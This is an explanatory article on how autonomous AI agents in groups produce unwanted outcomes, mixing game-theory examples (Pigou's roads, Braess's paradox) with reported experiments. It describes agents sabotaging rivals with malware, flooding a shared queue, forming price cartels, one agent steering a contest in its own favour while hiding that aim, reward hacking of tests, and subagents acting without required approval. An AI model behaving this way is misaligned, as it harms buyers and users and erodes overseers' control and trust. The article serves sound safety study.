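# Misaligned goals and unintended harm in autonomous multi-agent systems

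## Agents, objectives and what misalignment means in a group

Misalignment in a multi-agent system occurs when several autonomous systems, acting in one environment, together produce results that the people who deployed them did not want, or that harm someone else. Sometimes each system pursues its own goal and interferes with the others. In other cases, all of them pursue one goal that leaves out something people care about. The subject draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

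*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes two self-driving cars, each choosing between a motorway and a beachfront road for its passenger. On a scale that combines speed and comfort, an empty motorway is worth 6 points to a car and an empty beachfront road is worth 2. If both cars choose the motorway, congestion takes 3 points from each, and if both choose the beachfront, it takes 2 from each. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does. It scores 6 rather than 0 if the other car takes the beachfront, and 3 rather than 2 if the other car takes the motorway. Both therefore take the motorway and score 3 each. If they had split up, one would have scored 6 and the other 2, an average of 4. This loss occurs even though neither car malfunctioned or was instructed to slow anyone down.

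Each car is an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of an objective without a person approving each step. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the traditional design as a cycle in which the agent acts, observes what changed, updates its beliefs and decides what to do next. The passenger is the car's principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. Several agents whose actions affect one another's results make up a multi-agent system, whether or not they share a goal. Gal and Grosz point out that a self-driving car shares no overall goal with the drivers and pedestrians it meets.

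A local objective is what one agent is set to optimise for itself or its principal, such as its own travel time. A system-level objective is a quantity for the whole group that the agents are jointly set to optimise, such as total travel time. Agents that learn by trial and error get their objective through a reward, a number they receive after acting, which training pushes upward. The designer may base the reward on one agent's result or on the group's. In the two-car example, anyone can compute the average score, but neither car optimises it. Having both cars on the motorway is therefore an equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

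### Three senses of alignment

Researchers who build multi-agent systems often use "alignment" to mean the fit between the agents' goals, while AI safety researchers use it to mean the fit between a system and human intentions. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish three senses and illustrate them with the example of earthquake relief. Agents acting for a humanitarian charity, two national governments and a commercial logistics firm must deliver medical aid together, negotiating airspace permissions, routes and the division of supplies under time pressure.

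Objective alignment means that the agents' goals fit together well enough to complete the task, in this case delivering aid. Preferential alignment means that each agent acts according to its own principal's preferences. The charity wants aid to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the logistics firm wants low costs and fulfilled contracts. Human value alignment covers standards that apply to every agent: protecting life, acting openly, respecting law and sovereignty, and distributing aid without bias.

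An agent can meet one standard and miss another. Suppose the charity's agent gives up deliveries to a remote village in return for airspace permission. Aid moves quickly, the governments and the logistics firm get what they asked for, and the villagers, whom no agent represents, get nothing. Carichon and colleagues define "holistic" alignment as meeting all three senses at once, though they concede that an optimal solution may not always exist and that someone may have to choose among trade-offs. Their definition is a fair description of an ideal, but the separate senses are more useful for working out what went wrong in a particular case.

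Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that "misalignment" is also ambiguous in another way. It can mean that a system departed from a specified target, such as a user's intentions, or that its behaviour had harmful results. If a bad result is enough to prove misalignment, then misalignment explains every failure and nobody can test the claim. Results are also unreliable evidence of departure from a target, since an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time. By that standard the two cars were aligned, because the target was a good journey for the passenger and each car made the best choice open to it.

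### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts group failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but their actions don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues took two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, and gave one extra training on American driving rules and the other on Indian rules. The first learned to pull right for an emergency vehicle and the second to pull left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Copies without the extra training failed in two. Plain language can also cause miscoordination. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example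 of an alert to slow down because of road conditions, which different vehicles may interpret differently.

Conflict arises when agents with partly different goals end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), AI agents shared a codebase but had slightly different instructions about which programming language to convert it to. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the agents tried to shut one another down and escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

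Collusion is cooperation between agents that people wanted to compete or to act independently. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that resets prices in response to competitors, past prices and the weather. Assad and colleagues (2020), as reported by Hammond and colleagues, found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two sellers and by 9% across all markets with competition. The evidence for collusion is this pattern of margins, as nobody observed the programs agreeing on prices. They may not have needed to, because software can learn that matching a rival's high price is profitable.

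Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, except where decisions must be made in a split second or communication takes too many resources. They make no such forecast for conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives themselves diverge from the outcome people want and more capable agents may pursue those objectives with worse results.

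### Why faithful agents can still do harm

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish problems of control from problems of cooperation. It is a control problem when a car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the sea view, and a cooperation problem when two cars follow their passengers' wishes into the same traffic jam. Solving the control problem does not guarantee cooperation. They prove that in some games with two agents and two actions, the only equilibrium loses almost all the value at stake, even though each agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and always chooses its best response.

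Two agents can each serve their own principal faithfully and still leave both principals worse off. In a simple example, each agent either holds back or grabs, and each principal's outcome is scored from 0 to 100. If both agents hold back, each principal gets 99. If one grabs while the other holds back, the grabber's principal gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both grab, each gets 1. Grabbing earns an agent's principal one more point whatever the other agent does, so two perfectly faithful agents both grab, and each principal gets 1 point instead of 99.

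People who are affected by the agents but not represented by any of them have even less protection. In Germany, pricing software that raised a petrol station's margin served the station's owner well, but no agent was acting for the motorists who bought the petrol.

The grabbing agents illustrate efficiency loss, and the petrol stations illustrate harm. Efficiency loss means that the agents missed an available outcome that would have been better for all of them. Economists say that the outcome they reached lies off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Hammond and colleagues define conflict in these terms. Harm means that someone is made worse off or wronged. Colluding sellers can harm buyers with no efficiency loss among themselves, since every seller gains.

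The two cars show why the difference matters when someone proposes a remedy. Sending one car to the beachfront permanently raises the average from 3 to 4, but its passenger drops from 3 points to 2. If the cars take turns, each averages 4 and both passengers gain. So the traffic jam is an efficiency loss in the strict sense only if some arrangement like turn-taking is possible. A claim of harm also needs a baseline, because congestion leaves each passenger 3 points worse off than an empty motorway would, but still better off than the beachfront would.

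### Would the harm have occurred had the agent acted alone?

This question separates harm that comes from interaction from harm that one badly chosen objective would have caused by itself. Hammond and colleagues similarly exclude from their work any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. The test is to keep the agent and its objective the same and remove the other agents. A car alone on the motorway meets no congestion, so interaction caused the delay. The passenger who wanted the sea view still ends up on the motorway, so the car's objective is at fault. The sabotage in Anthropic's codebase depended on interaction, because an agent working there alone would have had no rival to sabotage.

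Some harms come from both a bad objective and the number of agents pursuing it. As one example of a conflict between selfish incentives and the common good, Hammond and colleagues describe an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one. The objective is bad even with a single assistant, which already leaves restaurants with empty tables. Adding thousands more makes the harm far larger and gives each user a reason to book early and widely before the tables run out.

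In other cases, no single action looks harmful. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) examines AI agents that draw on a shared reserve. Each withdrawal meets an agent's present need, but together they deplete the reserve and reduce later service for everyone. The test correctly attributes this harm to interaction, but it doesn't show how to divide the blame.

The test also needs adjusting when one organisation builds a team of agents for one job, because removing the others leaves one agent with only a fragment of the work. The fairer comparison gives the whole job to a single agent. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, ran that comparison on 12 tasks set in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. The teams met the business goals better than single agents did but followed the ethical rules less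 closely, partly because agents working on narrow pieces of a task dropped constraints that applied to the whole. Großmann cautions that neither this study nor similar ones established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The result is therefore evidence that organising agents into a team made their conduct worse, but not that it made perfectly aligned agents misaligned.

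### Is it all just bad specification?

A sceptic can answer that every one of these cases results from a badly written objective. If each car had counted the delay it causes to the other, the jam would not have formed. The arithmetic supports this, since the two cars score 8 points in total when one takes the motorway and the other takes the beachfront, but 6 when both take the motorway.

But the car that takes the beachfront no longer serves its passenger, who loses one point so that a stranger can gain three. The original objective correctly stated what the principal wanted. Calling it misspecified because a jam followed is the hindsight reasoning that Großmann warns against. When agents have different owners, nobody can rewrite all the objectives.

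Rewriting agents' instructions may not be enough to make them cooperate, even when one designer controls them all. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents compete for a fixed supply of computing power, each trying to maximise the quality of its own work. Some consistently refused to lower their requests, leaving others to lower theirs. Changing the agents' written instructions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and the study concludes that such systems may need coordination mechanisms or hard limits.

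A shared objective also doesn't settle who does what. If both cars aim to maximise the total, they still have to agree on which one goes to the beachfront. If both give way, both end up by the sea with 0 points, which is worse than the selfish result. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when two agents' preferences are arbitrarily close to identical, the only equilibrium can still waste nearly all the achievable benefit. The sceptic is right about cases where the lone agent would have done the same damage, and whether it would have must be checked in each case.

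### Measuring misalignment across a population

In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of misalignment in a population of people and machines. They divide life into problem areas, record each agent's goal in each area, and define misalignment as the probability that two agents drawn at random hold incompatible goals. When all the goals in an area exclude one another, this probability is 2S/[n(n − 1)], where n is the number of agents and S is found by multiplying the sizes of the two groups holding each pair of goals and adding up the products. Ten agents split evenly between two such goals score 50/90, or about 0.56. In large populations split evenly among k such goals, the score approaches (k − 1)/k.

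The full version also allows for partial conflict and for how much the issue matters to each agent. Kierans and colleagues apply it to a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation software. In their example, misalignment varies with the type of purchase, which labelling the software simply aligned or misaligned would hide. With the conflict levels and weights they assume, misalignment is 0.09 for groceries, where all three benefit from a quick and familiar order, and 0.42 for household goods, where the software maximises the value of the basket while the customer tries to avoid impulse purchases.

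Their driving case exposes a weakness in the score. The case covers self-driving cars and pedestrians across eight kinds of traffic event, from hitting a pedestrian to running a red light. Even with conflict set to its maximum, the score stays low at almost all times because it averages one life-or-death matter with seven that pedestrians care little about.

The score also describes only a single moment. It does not account for power relations between agents, and Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address whether an agent's actions turn out well or badly for that agent. It depends heavily on how the analyst words the goals, because two agents with the same goal count as fully compatible by definition. If the analyst records both cars' goal as "take the fastest road", their misalignment is zero, even though both end up in the same traffic jam.

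## When each agent pursues its own objective

The two cars score 6 points together instead of a possible 8, a loss of one quarter, but different scores would have given a different loss. To find out how large the loss can get, economists and computer scientists study models with many drivers, each of whom has almost no effect on overall traffic.

### Pigou's two roads

The simplest of these models goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 wrote about a choice between two roads. Suppose many drivers travel from one town to another every morning. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60x minutes, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it, so the trip takes 6 minutes if a tenth of them use it and 30 minutes if half do. Each driver's local objective is to arrive as soon as possible.

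As long as anyone is on the wide road, x is below 1 and the narrow road is faster, so drivers keep switching to it until everyone is there. Every trip then takes 60 minutes. This is the equilibrium, because the wide road also takes 60 minutes and nobody can save time by switching back.

Now take average travel time as the system-level objective. If a fraction x of the drivers use the narrow road, the average is

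60(1 − x) + 60x · x = 60(1 − x + x²).

The average travel time is lowest at x = ½, where it equals 60 × ¾ = 45 minutes. At this system optimum, half the drivers spend 60 minutes on the wide road and the other half spend 30 minutes on the narrow one. The price of anarchy, a name that comes from the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou, is the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. For these two roads it is 60/45, or 4/3.

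The loss comes from an externality, a harm that an agent's action does to others and that its own objective leaves out. With 1,000 drivers on the narrow road, each one adds 3.6 seconds to every other driver's trip, which is too little for anyone to notice but totals almost an hour. A driver who moved to the wide road would save the others that time, but the local objective gives no reason to move because the driver's own trip would still take 60 minutes.

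Nobody is worse off at the optimum than at the equilibrium, because the drivers on the wide road take 60 minutes in both cases. Those drivers gain only if everyone takes turns on the two roads, which brings each driver's average down to 45 minutes. A driver travelling alone would take the narrow road and arrive almost at once, so all of the delay comes from interaction between drivers.

### How large the loss can get

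Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum if delays are linear, meaning that the time on each road is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its traffic. This limit holds for networks of any size, with any number of starting points and destinations, so none does worse than Pigou's two roads. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, called this a "welcome surprise". They expect real city traffic to be closer to equilibrium than to the optimum, because drivers do not bear the delay they cause others, so it is useful to know how bad equilibrium can be.

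The limit of 4/3 no longer holds when delays rise more steeply. Suppose the narrow road takes 60x⁴ minutes instead of 60x. It is still never slower than the wide road, so everyone takes it and needs 60 minutes. But the best possible average is now about 28 minutes, reached when about 67% of drivers take the narrow road and spend 12 minutes on it. The price of anarchy is 2.15. With 60x¹⁰, the best average drops to about 17 minutes and the ratio rises to 3.5. The ratio keeps growing without limit as the power increases, because such a road has little delay until it is nearly full. Keeping a minority of drivers off it would save the rest most of an hour, but each driver in that minority would arrive sooner by joining the others.

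For these cases Roughgarden and Tardos proved a different kind of bound. However large the ratio, total travel time at equilibrium is no more than a perfect planner would need to route twice as many drivers, as long as more traffic never makes a road faster. In the 60x¹⁰ example, 1,000 drivers at equilibrium spend a total of 1,000 hours on the road, while 2,000 drivers routed by a perfect planner would spend about 1,285.

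Both results assume that each driver makes up a negligible part of the traffic. A few large agents can do worse. If the agents carry equal, sizeable loads and each must send its whole load along one route, the worst ratio for linear delays is 2.5.

### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that building another fast road to relieve a crowded one can make every driver slower.

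Roughgarden and Tardos use an example with a northern and a southern route between two towns. The northern route starts with a narrow road that takes 60x minutes, where x is the fraction of drivers using it, and continues on a wide road that takes 60 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Drivers divide evenly between the routes, and everyone needs 30 + 60 = 90 minutes.

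The authorities then open a link, so short that it takes no time to cross, from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern narrow road. The first driver to use it finds both narrow roads half full and arrives in 30 + 0 + 30 = 60 minutes, half an hour less than before. Others follow until everyone uses the link. Each narrow road then carries all the traffic and takes 60 minutes, so the trip takes 120. A driver who goes back to either old route saves no time, because a full narrow road and a wide road together also take 120 minutes.

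Every driver's trip now takes 30 minutes longer than before the link opened, even though each driver is still choosing the best route available. The best possible average remains 90 minutes. If a fraction y of drivers use the link and the rest divide evenly between the old routes, the average is 90 + 30y² minutes, so any use of the link raises it. The price of anarchy was 1 before the link opened and is 4/3 afterwards. Closing the link would help every driver without any need for turn-taking, so this is an efficiency loss in the strictest sense.

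The effect isn't specific to drivers. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a device by Cohen and Horowitz in which two springs and some strings hold up a heavy weight. Cutting the taut string between the springs makes the weight rise, just as closing the link speeds up traffic. The 4/3 bound also applies to the device, so whichever strings and springs someone cuts, the weight still hangs at least three quarters as far below the support as before.

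### When local objectives do no damage

Before the link opens, drivers in Braess's network reach the optimum even though each minimizes only their own travel time. Comparing two kinds of cost shows why. Drivers compare travel times, while a planner who wants the lowest total travel time has to compare marginal costs. The marginal cost of using a road is the driver's own travel time plus the delay that driver causes everyone else. If a road takes ℓ(x) minutes at traffic level x, its marginal cost is ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x), where the second term is the externality.

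For delays like the ones used here, Roughgarden and Tardos show that traffic is optimal exactly when no driver could switch to a route with a lower marginal cost, which is the driver's own travel time plus the delay imposed on others. Local objectives are therefore harmless if counting that delay would not change which route looks best. This is true of a network where no road ever slows down, since no driver delays another. It is also true of a choice between two roads that take 60x and 30x minutes, where x is the fraction of drivers on that road. A third of the drivers take the first road and two thirds take the second, so everyone needs 20 minutes. The marginal cost on each road is twice the travel time, so a planner would divide the traffic the same way.

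Traffic on Pigou's roads is inefficient because only drivers on the narrow road slow others down. At equilibrium both roads take 60 minutes, but an additional driver adds 60 minutes to total travel time on the wide road and 120 on the narrow one. Drivers compare only the travel times, so they ignore the delay they cause others.

In markets, people often rely on selfish choices to produce a good result. Two shops that each want more profit will undercut each other, and their customers pay less. Both shops would earn more if they stopped, but the public has no reason to want that. Whether an equilibrium counts as a failure therefore depends on whose interests are counted.

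### Repetition, communication and charges

These models leave out that real agents interact repeatedly, can communicate, and can be charged for the harm they cause. An economist might fairly object that a single round between strangers who can't communicate is the worst case, and that we can learn little from it about real agents.

Repeated interaction can give agents a reason to hold back. In the earlier example, the two agents' principals get 99 points each if both hold back but only 1 each if both grab. If each agent holds back until the other grabs, and from then on always grabs, then grabbing now gains one point in this round but loses 98 points in every later round. If p is the chance that another round follows, holding back is worth 99/(1 − p) in total, and grabbing is worth 100 + p/(1 − p). Holding back is at least as good whenever p is 1/99 (about 1%) or more.

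But always grabbing is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the payoffs alone don't determine which of the two the agents will settle on. The threat of punishment also works best between a few agents who can identify each other. A commuter among thousands can't tell who crowded the narrow road this morning, and can't punish that driver without punishing everyone else.

Communication helps agents find an outcome that is better for them but may be worse for people outside the conversation. The equilibrium of a one-off game therefore doesn't predict which outcome agents will reach, and the only way to find out is to run them together and observe. In theory, the most complete solution is to charge drivers for the delay they cause, because they would then choose the social optimum themselves. But someone must have the power to collect the charges and enough data to set them.

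### A flooded queue and a price cartel

In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies risks from the company's AI models, published a set of experiments with agents that all ran on Claude, the company's family of language models. In several of the experiments, each agent had its own objective.

In one of them, agents had to get jobs through a queue on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 of them, or about one in 20,500.

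The incentive is the same as on Pigou's narrow road. Asking more often takes an agent almost no effort and improves its chances against the others, while the congestion affects everyone. An agent alone in the queue would have had no one to outpace. The price of anarchy can't be calculated from these numbers, because Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system would have accepted if the agents had asked less often. The numbers also come from a single run. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules as a possible remedy, though whether that works would depend on the agents' instructions and their inclination to cooperate. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, favors building request quotas and waiting times into the system itself, where agents can't ignore them.

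A second experiment used a Bertrand game, the standard model of sellers who compete on price. All sellers offer the same product, and buyers go to the cheapest. If the product costs each seller 10 and everyone charges 15, a seller who charges 14.99 gets all the buyers. The others have the same reason to undercut, so in a one-round game the price should fall to about 10. Here, people want the agents to stay at the selfish equilibrium.

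Anthropic put between three and eight agents into such a market, gave them identical wholesale costs and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

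Anthropic counts both results as collusion. The first clearly is, but the second is harder to judge because sellers in perfect competition also end up charging identical prices, equal to cost. Matching prices are a sign of collusion only if they stay well above cost, and Anthropic doesn't report how high they were. The German petrol stations are better evidence on this point because researchers measured their margins.

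These agents formed a cartel without being told to. Each had an ordinary commercial objective that would have been harmless in a competitive market, and buyers lost out only because several sellers pursued it together. The cartel was possible because the agents interacted repeatedly and could communicate, the same conditions that help the two grabbing agents avoid a bad outcome.

### Three agents and one codebase

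The conflict over a shared codebase mentioned in the previous section tested what agents do when their instructions can't all be carried out. Anthropic started three copies of the same model on separate machines and told each to convert a Python program on a fourth machine into a different language. One had to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. At the start, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic did 120 runs for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

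The researchers sorted the runs by how the conflict ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one refused to continue. It ended in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. Some runs reached no settlement.

The results varied widely between models:

- Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, ended most runs by force or not at all. Dozens of their runs were still unresolved after four hours.
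- Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, which are newer, settled most runs within two hours.
- Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share of truces, according to a summary on the forum LessWrong, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*.
- Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, or about 118 of 120.

In many of the truces, the agents apologised in written messages, cleaned up the damage, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to step in. That is about as good an outcome as the situation allowed. But the 98% also includes runs in which a Mythos 5 agent won by force and later undid what it had done. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

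Other truces were less satisfactory. In several runs the Mythos 5 agents agreed to build all three versions and keep whichever performed best. The Rust agent proposed this contest after noting in its reasoning that Rust would probably win, and it reminded itself not to appear to be choosing measurements in its own favor. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up the work their users had asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce* treats this as a failure of delegation, because the agents made a decision that was their users' to make.

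Three incompatible versions can't all replace the same program, so at least two of the three users were bound to be disappointed. The truce can't be faulted for that alone, but no user had a say in which request survived. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, the agents solved the cooperation problem but created a control problem. An agent that stopped and asked would have avoided both problems.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* also points out that the researchers deliberately set up the contradiction and gave the agents full administrator rights, two conditions that seldom occur together in ordinary use. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test, but doesn't describe the case. The experiment is good evidence of how such a conflict develops, but it doesn't measure how often one occurs.

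### Why copies of one model fail together

The three agents in the codebase were copies of one model, as were the agents in many of the other experiments. Anthropic explains that an agent's behavior depends on the underlying model, the software built around it and its context (the instructions and other text it is working from). Two people in the same situation still differ in upbringing, experience and mood, but two agents with the same model, software and context have little to make them act differently, even when they could choose from an enormous range of actions.

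When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) with the same name. In several runs of a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, more than one agent called its first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was asked to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that could compile itself. The agents ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

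This is harmful only when the shared choice is a mistake. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 5% chance of making a serious error on a given day. An average of 1.5 agents will fail per day, whether or not their errors are related. If the errors are independent, a typical day has one or two failures, and the other agents can cover for them. If all 30 agents always act alike, on average 95 days out of 100 pass without any failure, and on the other five every agent fails at once. Tests on a single agent would show the same 5% error rate in both cases.

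Sameness is a particular problem when agents need to do different things. The average trip on Pigou's roads is shortest when half the drivers take each road, but copies that receive the same information and reason identically will all pick the same one. If 1,000 drivers each tossed a coin to choose, about 500 would end up on each road, and the average trip would take almost exactly 45 minutes. But a driver who cares only about their own trip has no reason to take the wide road when the coin toss assigns them to it.

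Being alike helps agents when they need to do the same thing. The copies of GPT-3.5 without extra training on national driving rules nearly always cleared the way for an emergency vehicle. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent chooses to hold back (cooperate) or grab (defect), agents certain to choose alike can only all do well by cooperating or all do badly by defecting. The agents in Anthropic's version could communicate and did all adopt the same strategy, but they then all defected at the same time, which ruined their scores.

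Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and come from different companies, but it still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. The first expectation is safer because every agent in the experiments was a Claude model.

### How far newer models have improved

Agents running newer models work together better, but partly by avoiding shared files. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals to change the shared code, and those running Opus 4.6 opened 980. Few of these proposals made it into the game, because they often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their proposals accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its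 own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with real work on shared files. The games were bad with every model, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

Agents work well separately when the task allows it. In a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The forum group used about four times as many tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and about half of the flaws it found were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both groups searched, the two methods did about equally well per token. An agent that missed a flaw did not damage the others' work, so the agents had little to coordinate.

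A test of group decisions gives a cleaner measure because it includes a single-agent comparison. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were each known to only one agent. Over 400 trials per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups' errors therefore came from how the agents shared and weighed information, not from their objective or their ability to judge the evidence.

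Much larger groups can now cooperate on hard problems when they have the right support. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents running an early version of that model reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents shared a single goal and a database, and worked under several layers of safety controls. A formal proof suits a large group unusually well because a computer can check each agent's contribution and no other user gives conflicting instructions.

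When agents have separate interests, greater skill hasn't reliably made them safer for outsiders. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes business simulations in which Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the older Opus 4.8. With so few runs, part of the gap could be chance. But Fable 5 was also the only model to propose fixing prices when it competed directly with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more simply because it dealt with the other agents much more than Opus 4.8 did.

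## When the shared objective leaves something out

When agents with separate goals get in one another's way, one remedy is to give them all the same goal. Suppose that the 1,000 cars on Pigou's two roads now share the system-level objective of minimizing average travel time. Half of them take the wide road, as the system optimum requires, and no car has a reason to switch roads, because switching would raise the average that they are all trying to lower.

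Suppose there is a school on the wide road. When drivers chose selfishly, they all used the narrow road and nobody passed the school. Under the shared objective, 500 cars pass it every morning. The cars no longer conflict with one another, but their objective includes only travel time and omits the danger to children crossing the road.

A single planner with the same objective would send the same 500 cars past the school, so the harm comes from the objective, not from interaction between agents. A group can still make the harm from a bad objective worse. It may find more ways to exploit a flawed measure, learn the wrong lessons from a shared reward, or divide the work so that no agent receives an important constraint.

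### Optimising a stand-in

Agents can only optimise what someone can measure, so designers often settle for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. They use passed tests as a proxy for working software, clicks for interest and, in some hospitals, spending for medical need. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a less reliable guide once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in the 1970s.

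Suppose ten programming agents work for an hour each. An hour of honest work adds 1 point to the team's test score and 1 point of real value. An hour spent exploiting a flaw in the tests adds 3 points to the score but removes 1 point of value, because it puts broken code into the product. Until an agent finds the flaw, the team finishes with 10 points of each, and the score would look like an excellent proxy for value. Once the agents know about the flaw, they can get the highest score, 30, by all exploiting it, which brings the value to −10.

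A large group of agents is likely to find the flaw sooner than a single agent. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of finding it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 agents will, and if they share their work, the rest can then use it too.

AI researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models to write code and rewarded them for passing automated tests. In one version, the models' instructions described several ways to cheat on the tests. Over training, the models passed the tests increasingly often but almost never passed a stricter check on which those tricks didn't work. Forbidding the tricks delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it.

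### Which action earned the reward?

Agents can learn the wrong behavior even from a well-chosen shared objective. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and reward at the same time. If they all receive the team's reward, it is hard to determine whether a particular agent's action produced it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

In a simple example, each agent in a team either helps, adding 1 point to the team's reward, or does nothing. While learning, every agent tries both equally often. An agent working alone needs to try each option only once to learn that helping raises the reward. In a team of ten, its choice still changes the reward by 1 point, but the choices of the other nine typically move the reward by about 1.5 points in either direction. An agent in a team of n needs about 4(n − 1) rounds for the effect of helping to be twice its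 standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. That is 36 rounds in a team of ten, about 400 in a team of 100 and about 4,000 in a team of 1,000.

The same confusion that makes learning less efficient can also reinforce harmful behaviour. Suppose one sales agent starts misleading customers in the same week that another cuts prices. Sales rise because of the lower prices, but both agents receive the reward, so training reinforces the deception as well as the price cut. A local objective would give each agent a clearer signal about its own sales, but would ignore its effect on everyone else.

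Many teams of language models have avoided the problem so far because nobody trains them as a team. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) observed that many multi-agent systems relied on elaborate prompts and predicted that this would change. Kimi's Agent Swarm is a partial step toward team training. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes it as training the main agent to allocate tasks while the models behind its subagents stay fixed. Training only one agent is simpler, but that agent still has to work out which of its assignments helped.

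### Constraints that reach nobody

Anchan and Sen (2026) explain in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that dividing a task spares each agent from working through a very long text, but information gets lost whenever one agent hands work to another. Whether a team beats a single agent therefore depends on the task.

The lost information may include a rule. Suppose a doctor asks for a referral letter and says not to send it before she has approved it. A lead agent assigns one agent to find the patient's records, another to draft the letter and a third to complete the referral. The instruction to wait isn't a task, so it doesn't naturally belong in any of the three assignments, and the lead agent leaves it out. All three agents follow their assignments as written, and the third, which has a fax tool, sends the letter before the doctor has approved it.

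*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 600 simulated office tasks, each of which reserved certain actions for the user's approval. The tasks involved no attackers or misleading instructions. Averaged over five models, single agents took a reserved action without approval in 0.4% of tasks, networks of equal agents in 0.7%, and teams under supervisors in 11.7%. For supervised teams, the rate was 2.7% with one level of supervision and 19.8% with three. These teams also completed the most work, 97.1% of tasks against about 86% for the other two arrangements.

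More than 70% of the lost constraints disappeared at the first handoff, regardless of how many levels were in the hierarchy. Constraints were not lost more often in deeper hierarchies, but agents there had more chances to act without them.

Agents can also pass a rule along but stop treating it as binding. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer notes that a document must not leave the company without security approval. The next message calls the approval a formality, and the agent that receives it sends the document. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this "constraint drift" and notes that each agent may look compliant when examined separately.

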